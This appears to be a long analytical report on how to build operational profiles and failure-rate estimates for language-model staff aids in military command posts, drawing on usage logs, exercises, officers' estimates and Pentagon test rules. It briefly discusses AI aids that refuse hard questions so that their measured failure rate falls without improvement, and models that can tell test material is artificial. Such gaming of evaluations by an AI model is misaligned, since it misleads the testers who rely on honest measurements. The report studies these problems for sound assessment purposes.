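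Conversations are a workable intermediate unit for most staff aids, but the assessor needs rules for where each one begins and ends. In Zhao's billing-dispute example, a conversation ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is transferred to a human, gives up or reaches a fixed limit on the number of exchanges. A command post would need its own rules, perhaps ending a conversation after 30 minutes of silence or a change of subject. Zhao considers it an open question whether independent assessors, given the same rules, would divide the same use into equivalent units.

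Counting prompts instead of conversations also changes the weights. Suppose the shares in the brigade's table are shares of conversations, and that a routine summary takes one prompt, a question across several documents takes three, conflicting sensor reports take six, and a report with planted content takes one. Counted by prompts, routine summaries drop from 70% to 39% of use, while conflicting sensor reports rise from 8% to 27%. An assessor who combined weights from a count of prompts with failure rates from tests of whole conversations would get neither the failure rate per prompt nor the failure rate per conversation.

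### What counts as a failure

CSIAC advises defining failure from the user's point of view, and warns that reliability in a field trial may differ from reliability in the laboratory because users and testers define failure differently. With language models, much of this difference comes from refusals and partial errors. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 15 contain a material error, such as placing a unit on the wrong bank of a river. Another 35 are mostly right but contain a lesser error, such as omitting a minor unit. In 50 cases the aid declines to answer, and 30 of these refusals are correct because the documents do not contain the answer. The other 900 outputs are fully acceptable.

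| What the tester counts as a failure | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Material errors only | 15 | 1.5% |
| Material and lesser errors | 50 | 5.0% |
| All errors and unjustified refusals | 70 | 7.0% |
| All errors and every refusal | 100 | 10.0% |

The rule for refusals also affects how developers behave. If no refusal counts as a failure, an aid that refuses everything gets a perfect score. If every refusal counts, developers have an incentive to make the aid guess. The third rule in the table avoids both problems, but it requires someone to check whether the documents contained the answer.

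Models differ in how often they decline to answer. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues that sorted the responses of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. A staff that relies on the aid to decline questions it cannot answer correctly could be worse off with the higher-scoring model.

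Partial errors are hard to score because outputs differ in length. If each fact in a summary has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, a summary with five facts has a 2.5% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 facts has a 9.5% chance. If any error counts as a failure, an aid can improve its pass rate by leaving facts out. The requirement therefore has to state which facts a summary must include.

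Failures of different severity are best covered by separate reliability claims. CSIAC recommends a few severity classes, based on how a failure affects the mission or safety, with a reliability objective for each. In Zhao's example, the acceptance rule covers only serious failures, such as materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details or a false report that the problem is solved. One set of tests can support several claims. If 300 random conversations produce no serious failures and 15 lesser ones, the 95% upper bounds are about 1% for serious failures and 7.6% for lesser ones. Combining them into one average score would allow many clumsily worded answers to count as much as an answer that places a unit on the wrong side of a river.

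### How finely to divide demands

Finer classes leave fewer tests for each class. With 600 tests and four equal classes, each class gets 150 tests, and if all pass, the upper bound on its failure rate is 2%. With 60 classes, each gets ten tests and the bound is 26%. With 300 classes, each gets two and the bound is 78%, which is practically no information. If the tests follow the profile, finer classes weaken only the bounds for individual classes, not the bound on the overall failure rate.

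Tunctürk and colleagues argue that a short usage log also does not justify precise beliefs about the weights, which are each class's share of demands. They use the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each share instead. If a class appears m times in a log of M demands, its share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s, often 1 or 2, controls how cautious the range is. With 50 logged demands and s = 2, a class that appears four times has a share between 7.7% and 11.5%, and a class that never appears has a share between 0 and 3.8%. The range is equally wide for every class. This hardly matters for a class with 70% of the demands, but if there are 40 classes with an average share of 2.5%, the range is wider than the typical share.

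Classes can also be too coarse, combining cases with different failure rates. The brigade's 20% failure rate on conflicting sensor reports, for example, might be an average over two kinds of conflict. Suppose the aid fails on 10% of cases in which two current reports disagree and on 50% of cases in which one report is out of date, and the outdated cases make up a quarter of the class. If the battle speeds up and outdated cases become half of the class, the failure rate rises from 20% to 30%, although neither the aid nor the weight of the class has changed.

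This error equals the change in the subgroup's share multiplied by the difference in failure rates, here 25% of 40 points, or 10 points. An assessor should therefore split a class when its parts probably differ in failure rate and their shares could plausibly change. Splitting gains little if either condition is missing. For example, formatted reports from two battalions can stay in one class if the aid handles them equally well, even if the number from each battalion varies widely.

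Williams suggests that when data are lacking, assessors can group rare operations and assign them equal probabilities. This is risky for the command post because planted reports are rare and have the highest failure rate. CSIAC allows for such cases with a separate profile for operations whose failure could be catastrophic. For small groups of ordinary users, Zhao suggests partial pooling, a statistical method that moves the estimate for a group with little data toward the average of similar groups. Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but it depends on the groups being similar.

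Research on language models often avoids the problem by using existing test sets as classes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no operational data, so they simulated a profile by weighting each test set by its number of questions and treating the questions within a set as equally likely. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to compare statistical methods. It would be arbitrary as a profile of use, because the weight of a class would depend on how many questions its test set contained.

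### Different wordings of the same demand

Even a well-chosen class leaves open how officers phrase their requests. Zhao's answer is a two-layer profile, like the one Pietrantuono and colleagues use for network services. The upper layer covers demands, such as asking whether a certain bridge is open to tracked vehicles, and the lower layer covers the wordings, formats and contexts in which these particular users would express each one. Combining them gives the failure probability:

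p = Σ P(d) × [ Σ K(x | d) × r(x) ]

Here P(d) is the probability of demand d, K(x | d) is the probability that a user with demand d sends the exact input x, and r(x) is the probability that the aid fails on x. The outer sum runs over all demands, and the inner sum runs over all inputs that express a given demand. Zhao calls the chance of success across the inputs for one demand "local probabilistic robustness".

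Suppose 50% of the officers who ask about the bridge write a full sentence, and the aid fails on 2% of these prompts. Another 40% use shorthand, and the aid fails on 10% of those. The remaining 10% paste in a garbled radio message with their question, and the aid fails on 30% of those. The overall failure rate for this demand is 8%. A tester who writes every prompt as a full sentence will measure 2%, and repeating the test a thousand times will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 8%.

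Two inputs express the same demand only if the same answers would be acceptable for both. "Is the bridge open?" and "Is the bridge open to tanks?" have nearly identical wording but can have different correct answers. Zhao therefore does not accept similar embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, as proof that two inputs are equivalent. Better evidence on wording would come from users' edits to their own prompts, naturally occurring alternative wordings, or controlled experiments. For example, an army could give 30 officers the same situation and ask each to type the question.

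If the shares remain uncertain, Zhao recommends a cautious figure based on the worst plausible distribution. In the bridge example, if garbled messages could make up 5% to 25% of the inputs, at the expense of full sentences, the failure rate would be between 6.6% and 12.2%, and the assessor would report 12.2%. Prompts drawn at random from actual use already contain the officers' own wording, so an assessor who has them should not add a further allowance for variation in wording, because that would count it twice.

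*Quantifying language models' sensitivity to spurious features in prompt design* (2024), by Sclar and colleagues, reports a 76-point difference in LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy between prompt formats, using prompts that included a few worked examples. Format could also affect comparisons between models, so a buyer who compares two aids with one prompt template might choose the wrong aid.

The 76-point difference came from an old model and was the largest observed, not a typical one. Zhao still uses it to illustrate the problem in 2026 and gives no comparable figure for a newer model. Effects may be smaller now, since Zhou and colleagues found that the instruction-adapted models were more stable across prompts. The experiment by Sclar and colleagues also could not show how often format causes failures in use, because this depends on which formats people use. The brigade would have to measure the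 effect on its own aid, for instance by running 50 demands in ten realistic wordings each and comparing the failure rates.

### Voas's objection

Jeffrey Voas, a software-testing researcher, objected in *Will the Real Operational Profile Please Stand Up?* (2000) that a profile of user inputs leaves out the program's environment, such as the operating system, the hardware and other programs. Two installations could receive identical user inputs and fail at different rates. The objection applies strongly to command posts. An officer might send the same question at 0900 and 0901 and get different answers because someone loaded new documents, a sensor feed stopped, or the network failed and the software switched to a smaller model on a local computer.

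Musa's later method partly addresses this. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), one of his teaching slides, lists external systems and the system itself among the things that can start an operation, and gives the telephone network as an example. A sensor feed that messages the aid without human involvement would therefore belong in the profile. Williams also tells assessors to consider the larger system around a product, because users cannot separate the two when something goes wrong. In her example, the whole telephone service is allowed 200 failures per million calls. The network accounts for 95 of these, the operating system for four and the hardware for one, leaving 100 for the new software. The brigade could divide an allowance the same way among its recognition software, search program, network and language model.

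However, a list of initiators would still miss a stale document collection or an overloaded server, because neither initiates a demand. It is better to include such conditions in the description of each demand. CSIAC defines an operation partly by the environmental factors that influence processing, and Zhao's profile for a language model includes retrieval and serving conditions as well as users and their intents. This is why the combinations counted above contain four retrieval states and six sensor feeds.

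Voas's objection is therefore correct about a profile made only of prompts. Widening the profile resolves the objection but adds more combinations and more record-keeping. The aid would have to record which documents it retrieved, how old each feed was and which model answered. Otherwise an assessor could not distinguish the question sent at 0900 from the same words sent a minute later.

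## Where armed forces could get the frequencies

A brigade that needs weights for its profile could consult a requirements document, the log of an aid already in use, records of exercises and past operations, or its own officers. Each source has some of the needed information, but the testers would not have access to all of them.

### The OMS/MP

The US military has long written an operational mode summary/mission profile (OMS/MP) to describe how it expects to use a piece of equipment. The mode summary lists the missions a system will perform, how often each occurs, and the share of the system's time or distance in each set of conditions. The mission profile describes the events and surroundings at each stage of one mission, from start to finish. An OMS/MP would give the share of a truck's miles on paved roads, on tracks and across country, or the share of a radio's hours spent transmitting,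 receiving and on standby.

The National Research Council, in *Reliability Growth* (2015), called a requirement testable if a test can objectively separate systems that meet it from systems that do not. A required number of miles between failures is not testable until someone states the driving conditions. Suppose a truck fails 0.2 times per 1,000 miles on paved roads, 0.4 times on tracks and 1.5 times across country. If the OMS/MP gives those surfaces shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the truck will average about 1,540 miles between failures. On a test course with 60% paved road, 30% tracks and 10% cross-country driving, it would average about 2,560. Testers therefore drive the mix in the OMS/MP, or measure the failure rate on each surface separately and weight the rates by the OMS/MP shares.

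The OMS/MP was an established part of the requirements paperwork. The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC, 2012) included a separate insert on OMS/MP policy in a guide for requirements writers. The Department of Defense's *RAMC Outline 2017* (2017), a template for the report that justifies a programme's reliability requirements, directed writers to identify any significant issues in the OMS/MP and the definitions of failure.

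An OMS/MP could supply the hours that the hypothetical brigade spends planning and fighting. Suppose it describes a 72-hour operation, with 24 hours of planning and 48 of fighting. If the staff sends the aid 20 demands an hour while planning and five while fighting, planning accounts for two thirds of the demands, and conflicting sensor reports make up 8% of the total, as in the earlier example. If the staff sends 20 an hour throughout, fighting accounts for two thirds, and conflicting reports rise to 13%. Both cases fit the same OMS/MP because an officer in a fight can consult the aid often or ignore it, whereas a truck on a cross-country mission has to drive across country.

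No language-model programme appears to have published an OMS/MP, perhaps partly because staffs receive chat portals as a general service, without the list of missions a vehicle would have. Programmes also tend to restrict access to these documents, so an unpublished one could exist.

The future of the OMS/MP is uncertain. The 2017 template belonged to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the Pentagon's process for setting requirements. *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the department decided in August 2025 to end JCIDS. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name for itself) gave the order in *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*. The joint council that used to validate each service's requirements must stop doing so, and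 the services now set their own, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon ends JCIDS in major requirements reform*.

The U.S. Air Force has already replaced the Capability Development Document with a new document, the SARD, under its *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026). Air Force sponsors no longer have to complete a full capability-based assessment, though they must summarise a similar analysis. The Army's guide provided its OMS/MP insert for Capability Development Documents. Use of the OMS/MP now depends on each service's rules, and it is unclear whether their new documents will keep it. The practice may well survive, because testers still need to know what mix of use to reproduce.

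### What the GenAI.mil log records

A log of real use contains users' demands in their own words. The largest military log of language-model use probably belongs to GenAI.mil, the portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025.

Press figures for the number of GenAI.mil users conflict. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gave 1.5 million users in its headline but 1.5 million daily users in its summary. Five days later, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million users without calling them daily. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) followed at the start of July. In August, Military Times reported more than 1.7 million unique users and attributed the number to the department. Later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham,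 2026) attributed the figure in its title to a top Pentagon official.

The daily figure is probably a mistake. If 1.5 million people had used the portal every day in June, that would be nearly nine in ten of everyone who had tried it by August. September's weekly count is also hard to reconcile with August's total of everyone who had ever used the portal. Unless the department changed how it counts users, about 300,000 people would have had to join within a few weeks. Growth that fast is possible, because ChatGPT and Grok were both added to the portal in August and the department wants it to serve more than 3 million people.

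User counts, like formation counts, are a poor guide to demands. If 5% of 2 million weekly users send 100 demands each and the rest send two each, that 5% sends 72% of the demands.

Even a full log would describe different work from the brigade's. Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend to use the portal's models for combat, according to Military Times, and the department is developing separate tools for classified networks. People use GenAI.mil for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. Hale's article is about officials who use it to draft reports to Congress. The most clearly military public example comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, where nine writers used the portal to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, work that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Even that drafting is very different from the brigade's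 work, where someone might ask at two in the morning whether a bridge is still standing.

Rules and habits also determine what gets into the log. The Navy forbids users to enter personally identifiable or health information, so demands that need it are missing. It also ordered its organisations to move to the portal by 30 April, so some of the use reflects that order rather than a need. A defence official recommended Gemini, Google's model, for search and ChatGPT for work with text. If users follow that advice, each model's log will show only the work users thought suited it. The brigade at Fort Polk did not use language models for courses of action, so its log would contain no such demands. An assessor who used that log as a forecast would predict none even for a better model.

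The log's large size doesn't help with any of this. In a random sample of 1,000 logged conversations, a class with a true share of 2% will usually appear between 11 and 29 times, giving an estimate of 1.1% to 2.9%. With 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to between 1.9% and 2.1%. But if the portal's rules exclude the work that produces a class, its share of the log will be zero however many conversations the assessor reads.

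The GenAI.mil log is more promising as evidence of how officers word their requests. A captain who types six words and expects the aid to find the report probably does the same on a classified system. An assessor could therefore take the class weights from elsewhere and use the log to learn how officers ask for a summary, how often they paste in a whole document and how often they leave out the date. Fatigue and haste may change those habits in combat, so the assessor would need to check the wordings against at least a small sample from an exercise.

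### How civilian companies count private conversations

Two AI companies have published usage distributions from private conversations, using methods that limit what their staff can read. Anthropic's system, Clio, dates from 2024. A language model reads each conversation and writes short notes, such as what the user wanted. Software groups similar notes into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster that omits private details. Analysts see only the clusters that reach a minimum size. In a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the largest cluster was web and mobile app development, with over 10% of conversations. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

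*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and outside economists, used a language model to sort messages from about a million conversations into a fixed list of categories. No one on the research team read the messages. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use, while computer programming made up 4.2%. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%.

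A 20-point change in one year, in a product that kept its name, suggests that a military profile would also go out of date quickly. The two studies also suggest that one chatbot's profile is a poor substitute for another's, because programming is much more prominent in the Claude data. The percentages are not strictly comparable, though, since Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages.

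Both methods could give an armed force the weights of its classes, but they sort by topic, which groups an easy question about a bridge with one that rests on a stale report. Sorting errors also distort the weights of rare classes the most. Suppose 2% of demands involve conflicting reports, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly adds 3% of the others. The measured share will be 4.7%, more than double the true one.

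An assessor who knows the two error rates can undo this:

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a classifier flags 4.74% of inputs, detects 90% of true cases and has a 3% false alarm rate, the estimated true frequency is (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 2%. If the assessor believes the false alarm rate is 2%, the same formula gives 3.1%. For a rare class, a small mistake about the classifier's error rates outweighs any gain from a longer log, so people have to label a sample by hand.

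### Turning logged conversations into tests

Testers can also take test items directly from a log, without writing a profile. In the system card it released with GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI reported factual error rates on prompts representative of ChatGPT's traffic. Another model with web access checked the claims, and human checkers agreed with it about 75% of the time. Later that year, OpenAI researchers described a method in which they take a past conversation, delete the last reply and have a new model write it again.

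For a staff aid, the advantage is that every item comes with its attachments and its place in a conversation. A random sample also keeps the officers' wording and the mix of classes, so the upper confidence bounds apply to the period of use from which it was drawn.

The method is flawed for long conversations because the user's later messages respond to the old model's replies. If the old model misread a report and the officer spent three messages correcting it, the new model is tested on a conversation that it might never have caused. Testing only first messages avoids this but leaves out later messages, where errors may build up.

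Replaying an old question also requires a record of the retrieved documents and sensor feeds that went with it, the same record needed to answer Voas's objection. Testing retrieval as well as the language model requires a copy of the whole document collection as it stood at the time. Someone also has to judge the new reply, perhaps months after the people who knew the situation have moved on. None of this is technically difficult, but an army has to decide to record the material before the aid goes into use.

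### Could this work on a classified network?

A language model could probably sort or replay conversations on a classified network without any text leaving, since language models already run on such networks. For GenAI.mil, OpenAI said that data stay isolated within the government environment and do not train or improve its public or commercial models. A similar arrangement on a classified network would presumably keep developers from using military logs as they use their own traffic, so government testers or contractors with clearances would have to do the sorting and replaying.

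The first difficulty is that Clio protects privacy by hiding small clusters, and a brigade staff is small. If the software hid every cluster with fewer than 50 users, a staff of 60 would see only the tasks that nearly everyone performs. Pooling many brigades would solve that, but it would average together units with different missions. The rare classes, which matter most for the failure estimate, would also stay hidden unless many units encountered them.

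The second problem is secrecy within the network. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology company, told a Washington-area conference that AI can produce conclusions more sensitive than any of its sources. In his example, reported by MeriTalk, a system combines maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data, each properly protected, and works out which units will struggle over the next 60 days. A usage profile is the same kind of conclusion. An enemy who saw a sudden rise in questions about river crossings in one sector would learn where a division intends to go, even if the profile contained no prompts. The profile could therefore need the same protection as the plans behind it, and the developer who most wants to see it might not be allowed to.

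To measure the classifier's error rates, people would have to read perhaps 500 conversations, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. It is harder to find someone with the authority to let a tester read what a staff asked its aid during an operation. The log may include officers' doubts about their commander's plan, and officers who know that testers will read it may ask different questions.

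### Exercises and old message traffic

An exercise allows testers to log every demand from a staff doing something like its wartime job, on a network built for the purpose. Another advantage over operational logs is that testers can score the aid's answers against the truth, because the controllers know where every simulated unit really is.

However, the exercise planners decide how often the radios fail, how often two sensors disagree and whether the enemy plants false reports. If the script contains four planted reports, the log will contain about four, so that count reflects the script. Exercises are better evidence of how officers react to events than of how often events happen. For example, they can show whether staff ask the aid once, six times or not at all when two sensors disagree, because planners do not script that response. The OMS/MP calculation lacked this number, and conflicting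 reports made up 8% or 13% of use depending on the demands per hour.

Conversations within one exercise are correlated, as are questions about one scenario, so counting each conversation as separate evidence overstates the evidence from that exercise. If the true share of conflicting reports varies between exercises with a standard deviation of five percentage points, one exercise can estimate the long-run average only to within about ten points either way, even if the staff holds thousands of conversations. Ten exercises would narrow that to about three points.

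The XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil for its exercise order, and planners could also use a language model to write the simulated reports. These would probably be tidier than reports from a tired sergeant, so an aid tested on them could look better than it is.

Armed forces could get some frequencies from old message traffic, the reports, logs and chat messages that headquarters have kept from real operations. It shows how many reports arrive in a night, how many are late or garbled, and how often two of them disagree. It seldom contains questions to an aid, because officers put their questions to each other, often aloud. Archives also over-represent messages that got through. A radio report too broken to transcribe may leave no trace, although a similar one would reach the aid today as a partial transcript.

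For some aids, the message traffic is nearly the whole profile. According to MeriTalk, a Spot Report Agent that the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built for the White House's World Cup task force cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A tool that handles every incoming report doesn't depend on users choosing to query it, so a year of past reports would give its demand classes and their weights almost directly. But the tool may change the traffic. When a report takes 90 seconds instead of 20 minutes, people are likely to report smaller events, and the past reports will understate the share of those events.

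Both records also cover particular opponents, and the exercise records come from peacetime. A future enemy has no reason to behave like those opponents.

### Asking the officers

Where no record exists, an assessor can ask people who know the work. The GenAI Task Force already does something close to this. Its lead, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, said his team embeds with units to learn their use cases, and it built one agent with the 101st Airborne Division from a tent at Fort Campbell. Such visits can produce a good list of demands, but the assessor has to ask for numbers to turn that list into weights.

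An intelligence officer may have a fair idea of how many reports reached the command post on a busy night and how many contradicted each other, but will struggle to say what percentage of questions to a language model would concern contradictions, especially without having used one. The assessor should ask for counts of familiar events, with a low and a high figure as well as a best guess, and convert them to percentages separately. It also helps to begin with questions whose answers are on record, such as how many messages the unit sent in its last exercise, and give more weight to the estimates of officers who did well on them.

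Officers' estimates are of limited use for rare events. If five officers put the share of demands with planted content at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%, the mean is 2.7% and the median is 1%. Most of that difference comes from the 10% estimate, and nothing in the answers shows whether it is wrong. Planted reports that worked went unnoticed, so even veterans' experience is a poor guide. An assessor should carry the whole range into the failure estimate.

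Officers' estimates are most useful as a starting point that records can later correct. Suppose officers estimate that 10% of demands involve conflicting reports, and the assessor gives their opinion the same weight as 20 logged conversations. An exercise then yields 100 conversations, three of them about conflicting reports. The combined estimate is (2 + 3) / (20 + 100), or 4.2%. With a weight of 200 conversations, the estimate would be 7.7%. The choice of weight is a judgement, and the assessor should publish it with the result.

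### What the rules require of test data

Testers need official backing to get at any of these sources. The nearest US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. It expressly excludes generative AI, the category that includes language models, until test procedures for it "mature". The manual therefore does not bind anyone who tests the brigade's aid, though it does show what the Pentagon's testers regard as good data. (A separate Pentagon guidebook from 2025 covers the developmental tests that come earlier.)

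The manual requires an independent test dataset that developers never see and that shares no items with the data used to build or tune the model. It must be "operationally representative", draw on existing scenarios such as defence planning scenarios, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both, and it should grow over time. Programme managers must appoint a trusted agent to help develop and maintain the test data. This agent could also hold a classified usage log and give testers a random sample without showing it to the developer.

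Under the manual, representativeness depends partly on which combinations of features the test data contain. Testers must set criteria for an adequate test, and one suggested measure compares the feature interactions in the test data with those in the operational environment. A dataset could score well on that measure and still have the wrong frequencies if it contained every combination but included rare ones as often as common ones.

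The independent set also has to include new kinds of example, to show that the system can cope with changing conditions. This is sensible, but the pass rate on the whole set may then differ from the pass rate in use. Suppose a set has 800 items typical of use and 200 unfamiliar ones, and an aid fails on 3% of the typical items and 25% of the unfamiliar ones. Its failure rate on the whole set is 7.4%. If unfamiliar inputs make up 2% of real demands, its failure rate in use is about 3.4%. Testers who report the two rates separately can recompute the total for any share of unfamiliar inputs.

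There is no sign yet of a revision of the manual that covers language models. As of July 2026, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a web page of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), still described the 2024 instruction that the manual falls under. The manual also made the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance on testing AI, but that office's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. The figure comes from a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, described in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that the division had not organised meetings of its working council partly because it was prioritising guidance for generative AI, so some guidance is evidently in preparation.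 The office has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and its programmes continue.

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, are more general. They require AI applications to have explicit, well-defined use cases, and members to test each application within those use cases throughout its life. Unlike the US manual, the principles don't exempt generative AI, and they don't mention how often each use occurs. An ally could meet them for the brigade's aid by listing the four classes of demand and testing the aid on each, without estimating any weights.

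## Why inputs in war differ from those in tests

Even if the brigade drew careful weights from usage logs, exercise records and officers' estimates, they would describe past events and present habits, but the aid has to work in a war that has not started. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the inputs seen in testing and those met in use. It has several causes in a command post. The work changes with the phase of the conflict, the place and the enemy, and users change what they ask. An opponent writes some of the inputs, and the aid's own answers lead to others. A model may also be able to detect that test material is artificial.

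### Changed mix and changed difficulty

A shift from test inputs to wartime inputs can alter how often each class of demand occurs, which changes the weights wᵢ in the overall failure probability p = w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ. It can also make the demands within a class harder, which raises that class's failure rate fᵢ.

Testers can correct for a changed mix of demands by reweighting their existing results, without running new tests. If conflicting sensor reports rise from 8% to 18% of demands, testers multiply the failure rate they measured for each type of demand by its new share and add the results. They cannot do this for demands harder than those they tested, because they have no failure rates for them.

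The same event can be a change of mix or a change of difficulty, depending on which inputs a tester used. Suppose two laboratories each test the aid on summaries of 500 intercepted messages. The first uses 400 messages in Russian, on which the aid fails 2% of the time, and 100 in Persian, on which it fails 8% of the time, for an overall failure rate of 3.2%. If war breaks out with a Persian-speaking enemy, the first laboratory can put all the weight on its Persian results and report 8%. The second used only Russian messages and measured 2%, so it cannot reach 8% by reweighting its results.

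In the extreme case, a class of input did not exist before the war, so it has a weight in the operational profile but no measured failure rate.

### The first weeks of a war

The US war with Iran, which began in February 2026 as Operation Epic Fury, shows how quickly new demands appear. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that leaders at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, put data scientists beside the operators in its operations centre for the first time. The command's chief data and AI officer wanted a working version of each tool within 24 hours, and the team built about 33 apps in the first two weeks.

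One tool helped the command's political adviser make sense of a stream of State Department cables by picking out and summarising those likely to affect transport, such as cables about access to bases or limits on overflight. Another let the commander ask each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours and get an answer in about 15 seconds. This previously took four or five people several hours.

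A profile written in January would probably have had no row for the adviser's cables. In Musa's terms, the war added users and functions within days, although the command's mission stayed the same. The figure of 33 is limited evidence because it includes dashboards that may not use a language model, and it measures how many tools people built, not how often anyone used them.

The tempo also changed quickly. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cites a court filing in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put the total for the first four days at 2,000. If both figures count the same strikes, the rate fell from about 1,000 on the first day to about 333 a day over the next three. Stanley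 credited Grok, while The Decoder names Claude. His filing also defended the power supply of xAI, Grok's maker, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

Target counts only indirectly indicate what officers asked a language model. Maven's total of six million pages a day, which Stanley also gave, covers targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment together, and there is no peacetime figure to compare it with. Measuring this shift properly would require the mix of demands by class before and during the war, which nobody has published.

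The mix of demands would differ in another war. Questions about overflight depend on which countries lie along the route, and an enemy that jams radios well will cause more garbled reports. War probably also makes familiar demands harder. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*) that the next strike could follow in under four hours. Staff working at that speed will paste in reports that nobody has checked. The tidy reports used in laboratory tests may be much easier to handle, even when they belong to the same demand class.

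### Users change what they ask

The aid can also change its own input profile. For example, a better model might lead the brigade at Fort Polk to start asking for courses of action.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that judges an applicant to be risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Their central device is a map D(θ), the distribution of cases that results when someone deploys a model with settings θ. For a staff aid, θ would cover the model, its instructions and its document collection, and D(θ) would be the operational profile that officers produce once they have that aid. The failure probability in use is then:

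p(θ) = average of fail(x; θ) over inputs x drawn from D(θ)

Here fail(x; θ) is the chance that the aid fails on input x. Replaying logged conversations through a new model measures a different quantity:

average of fail(x; θ_new) over inputs x drawn from D(θ_old)

How well an aid performs can change which inputs officers give it. Suppose officers bring it conflicting sensor reports more often when it handles them well, so that these reports' share of all inputs is 2% plus a tenth of the aid's success rate on them. The old aid succeeds on 40% of these reports, so they make up 6% of its inputs. The new aid succeeds on 80% of them and fails on 2% of all other inputs. Replaying the old aid's log through the new aid predicts a failure rate of 3.1%. Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of estimate, in which one model is scored on the inputs another model produced, the decoupled performative risk.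 In use, conflicting reports rise to 10% of the new aid's inputs, and its failure rate is 3.8%.

Perdomo and colleagues also studied what happens if developers keep retraining a model on the newest data. In their simplest example, a model forecasts coin flips whose odds depend partly on a known feature and partly on the forecast itself. If the feature has a strength of 0.2 and the forecast a strength of 0.1, fitting the model to data from before deployment gives a value of 0.2. Refitting it on the data that follow gives 0.22, then 0.222, and the sequence settles at 0.2 / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.2222. Once the value has settled, the latest data also describe the next period, as testers who rely on logs need them to.

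The proof that repeated retraining settles on a stable model applies only when a small change in the model causes at most a limited change in the inputs. Transportation Command's 24-hour cycle probably violates this condition, because a new app lets people ask questions they could not have asked the day before.

The best measurements of how users change come from studies of civilians. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied English-language conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They used a language model to sort about 175,000 of them by purpose.

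| Purpose of the conversation | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information on a more complex question | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 users and found that most hardly changed their behavior. The shift came mainly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones, rather than from people learning what the chatbot does well. The study left out everyone who had used the chatbot in the first three months of 2024, so it describes a growing pool of newcomers, not the whole service.

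Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 users of a free public service. They found that people settled on a way of phrasing requests within a few sessions and used a fairly small set of expressions for a much wider range of tasks. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that heavy users may be over-represented in these data.

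If military staffs behave like these civilians, gradual learning matters less than the arrival of new people and new models. Armed forces change both often. Officers rotate between posts, and CBS News reported that the Pentagon called for removing Anthropic's technology from military operations within six months. A log from before such a change would be a poor guide to the wording of inputs as well as to their weights in the profile.

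When users change what they ask, mostly the mix of questions changes, so testers can correct for it by reweighting their results once they know the new weights and have tested every class of question. An aid can also influence what users ask in ways that make it look better than it is. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, in which a model gets better at predicting the cases it receives, from steering, in which it changes the cases. An aid that refuses hard questions will soon receive fewer of them, so its failure rate may fall even though it has not improved.

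### An opponent chooses some of the inputs

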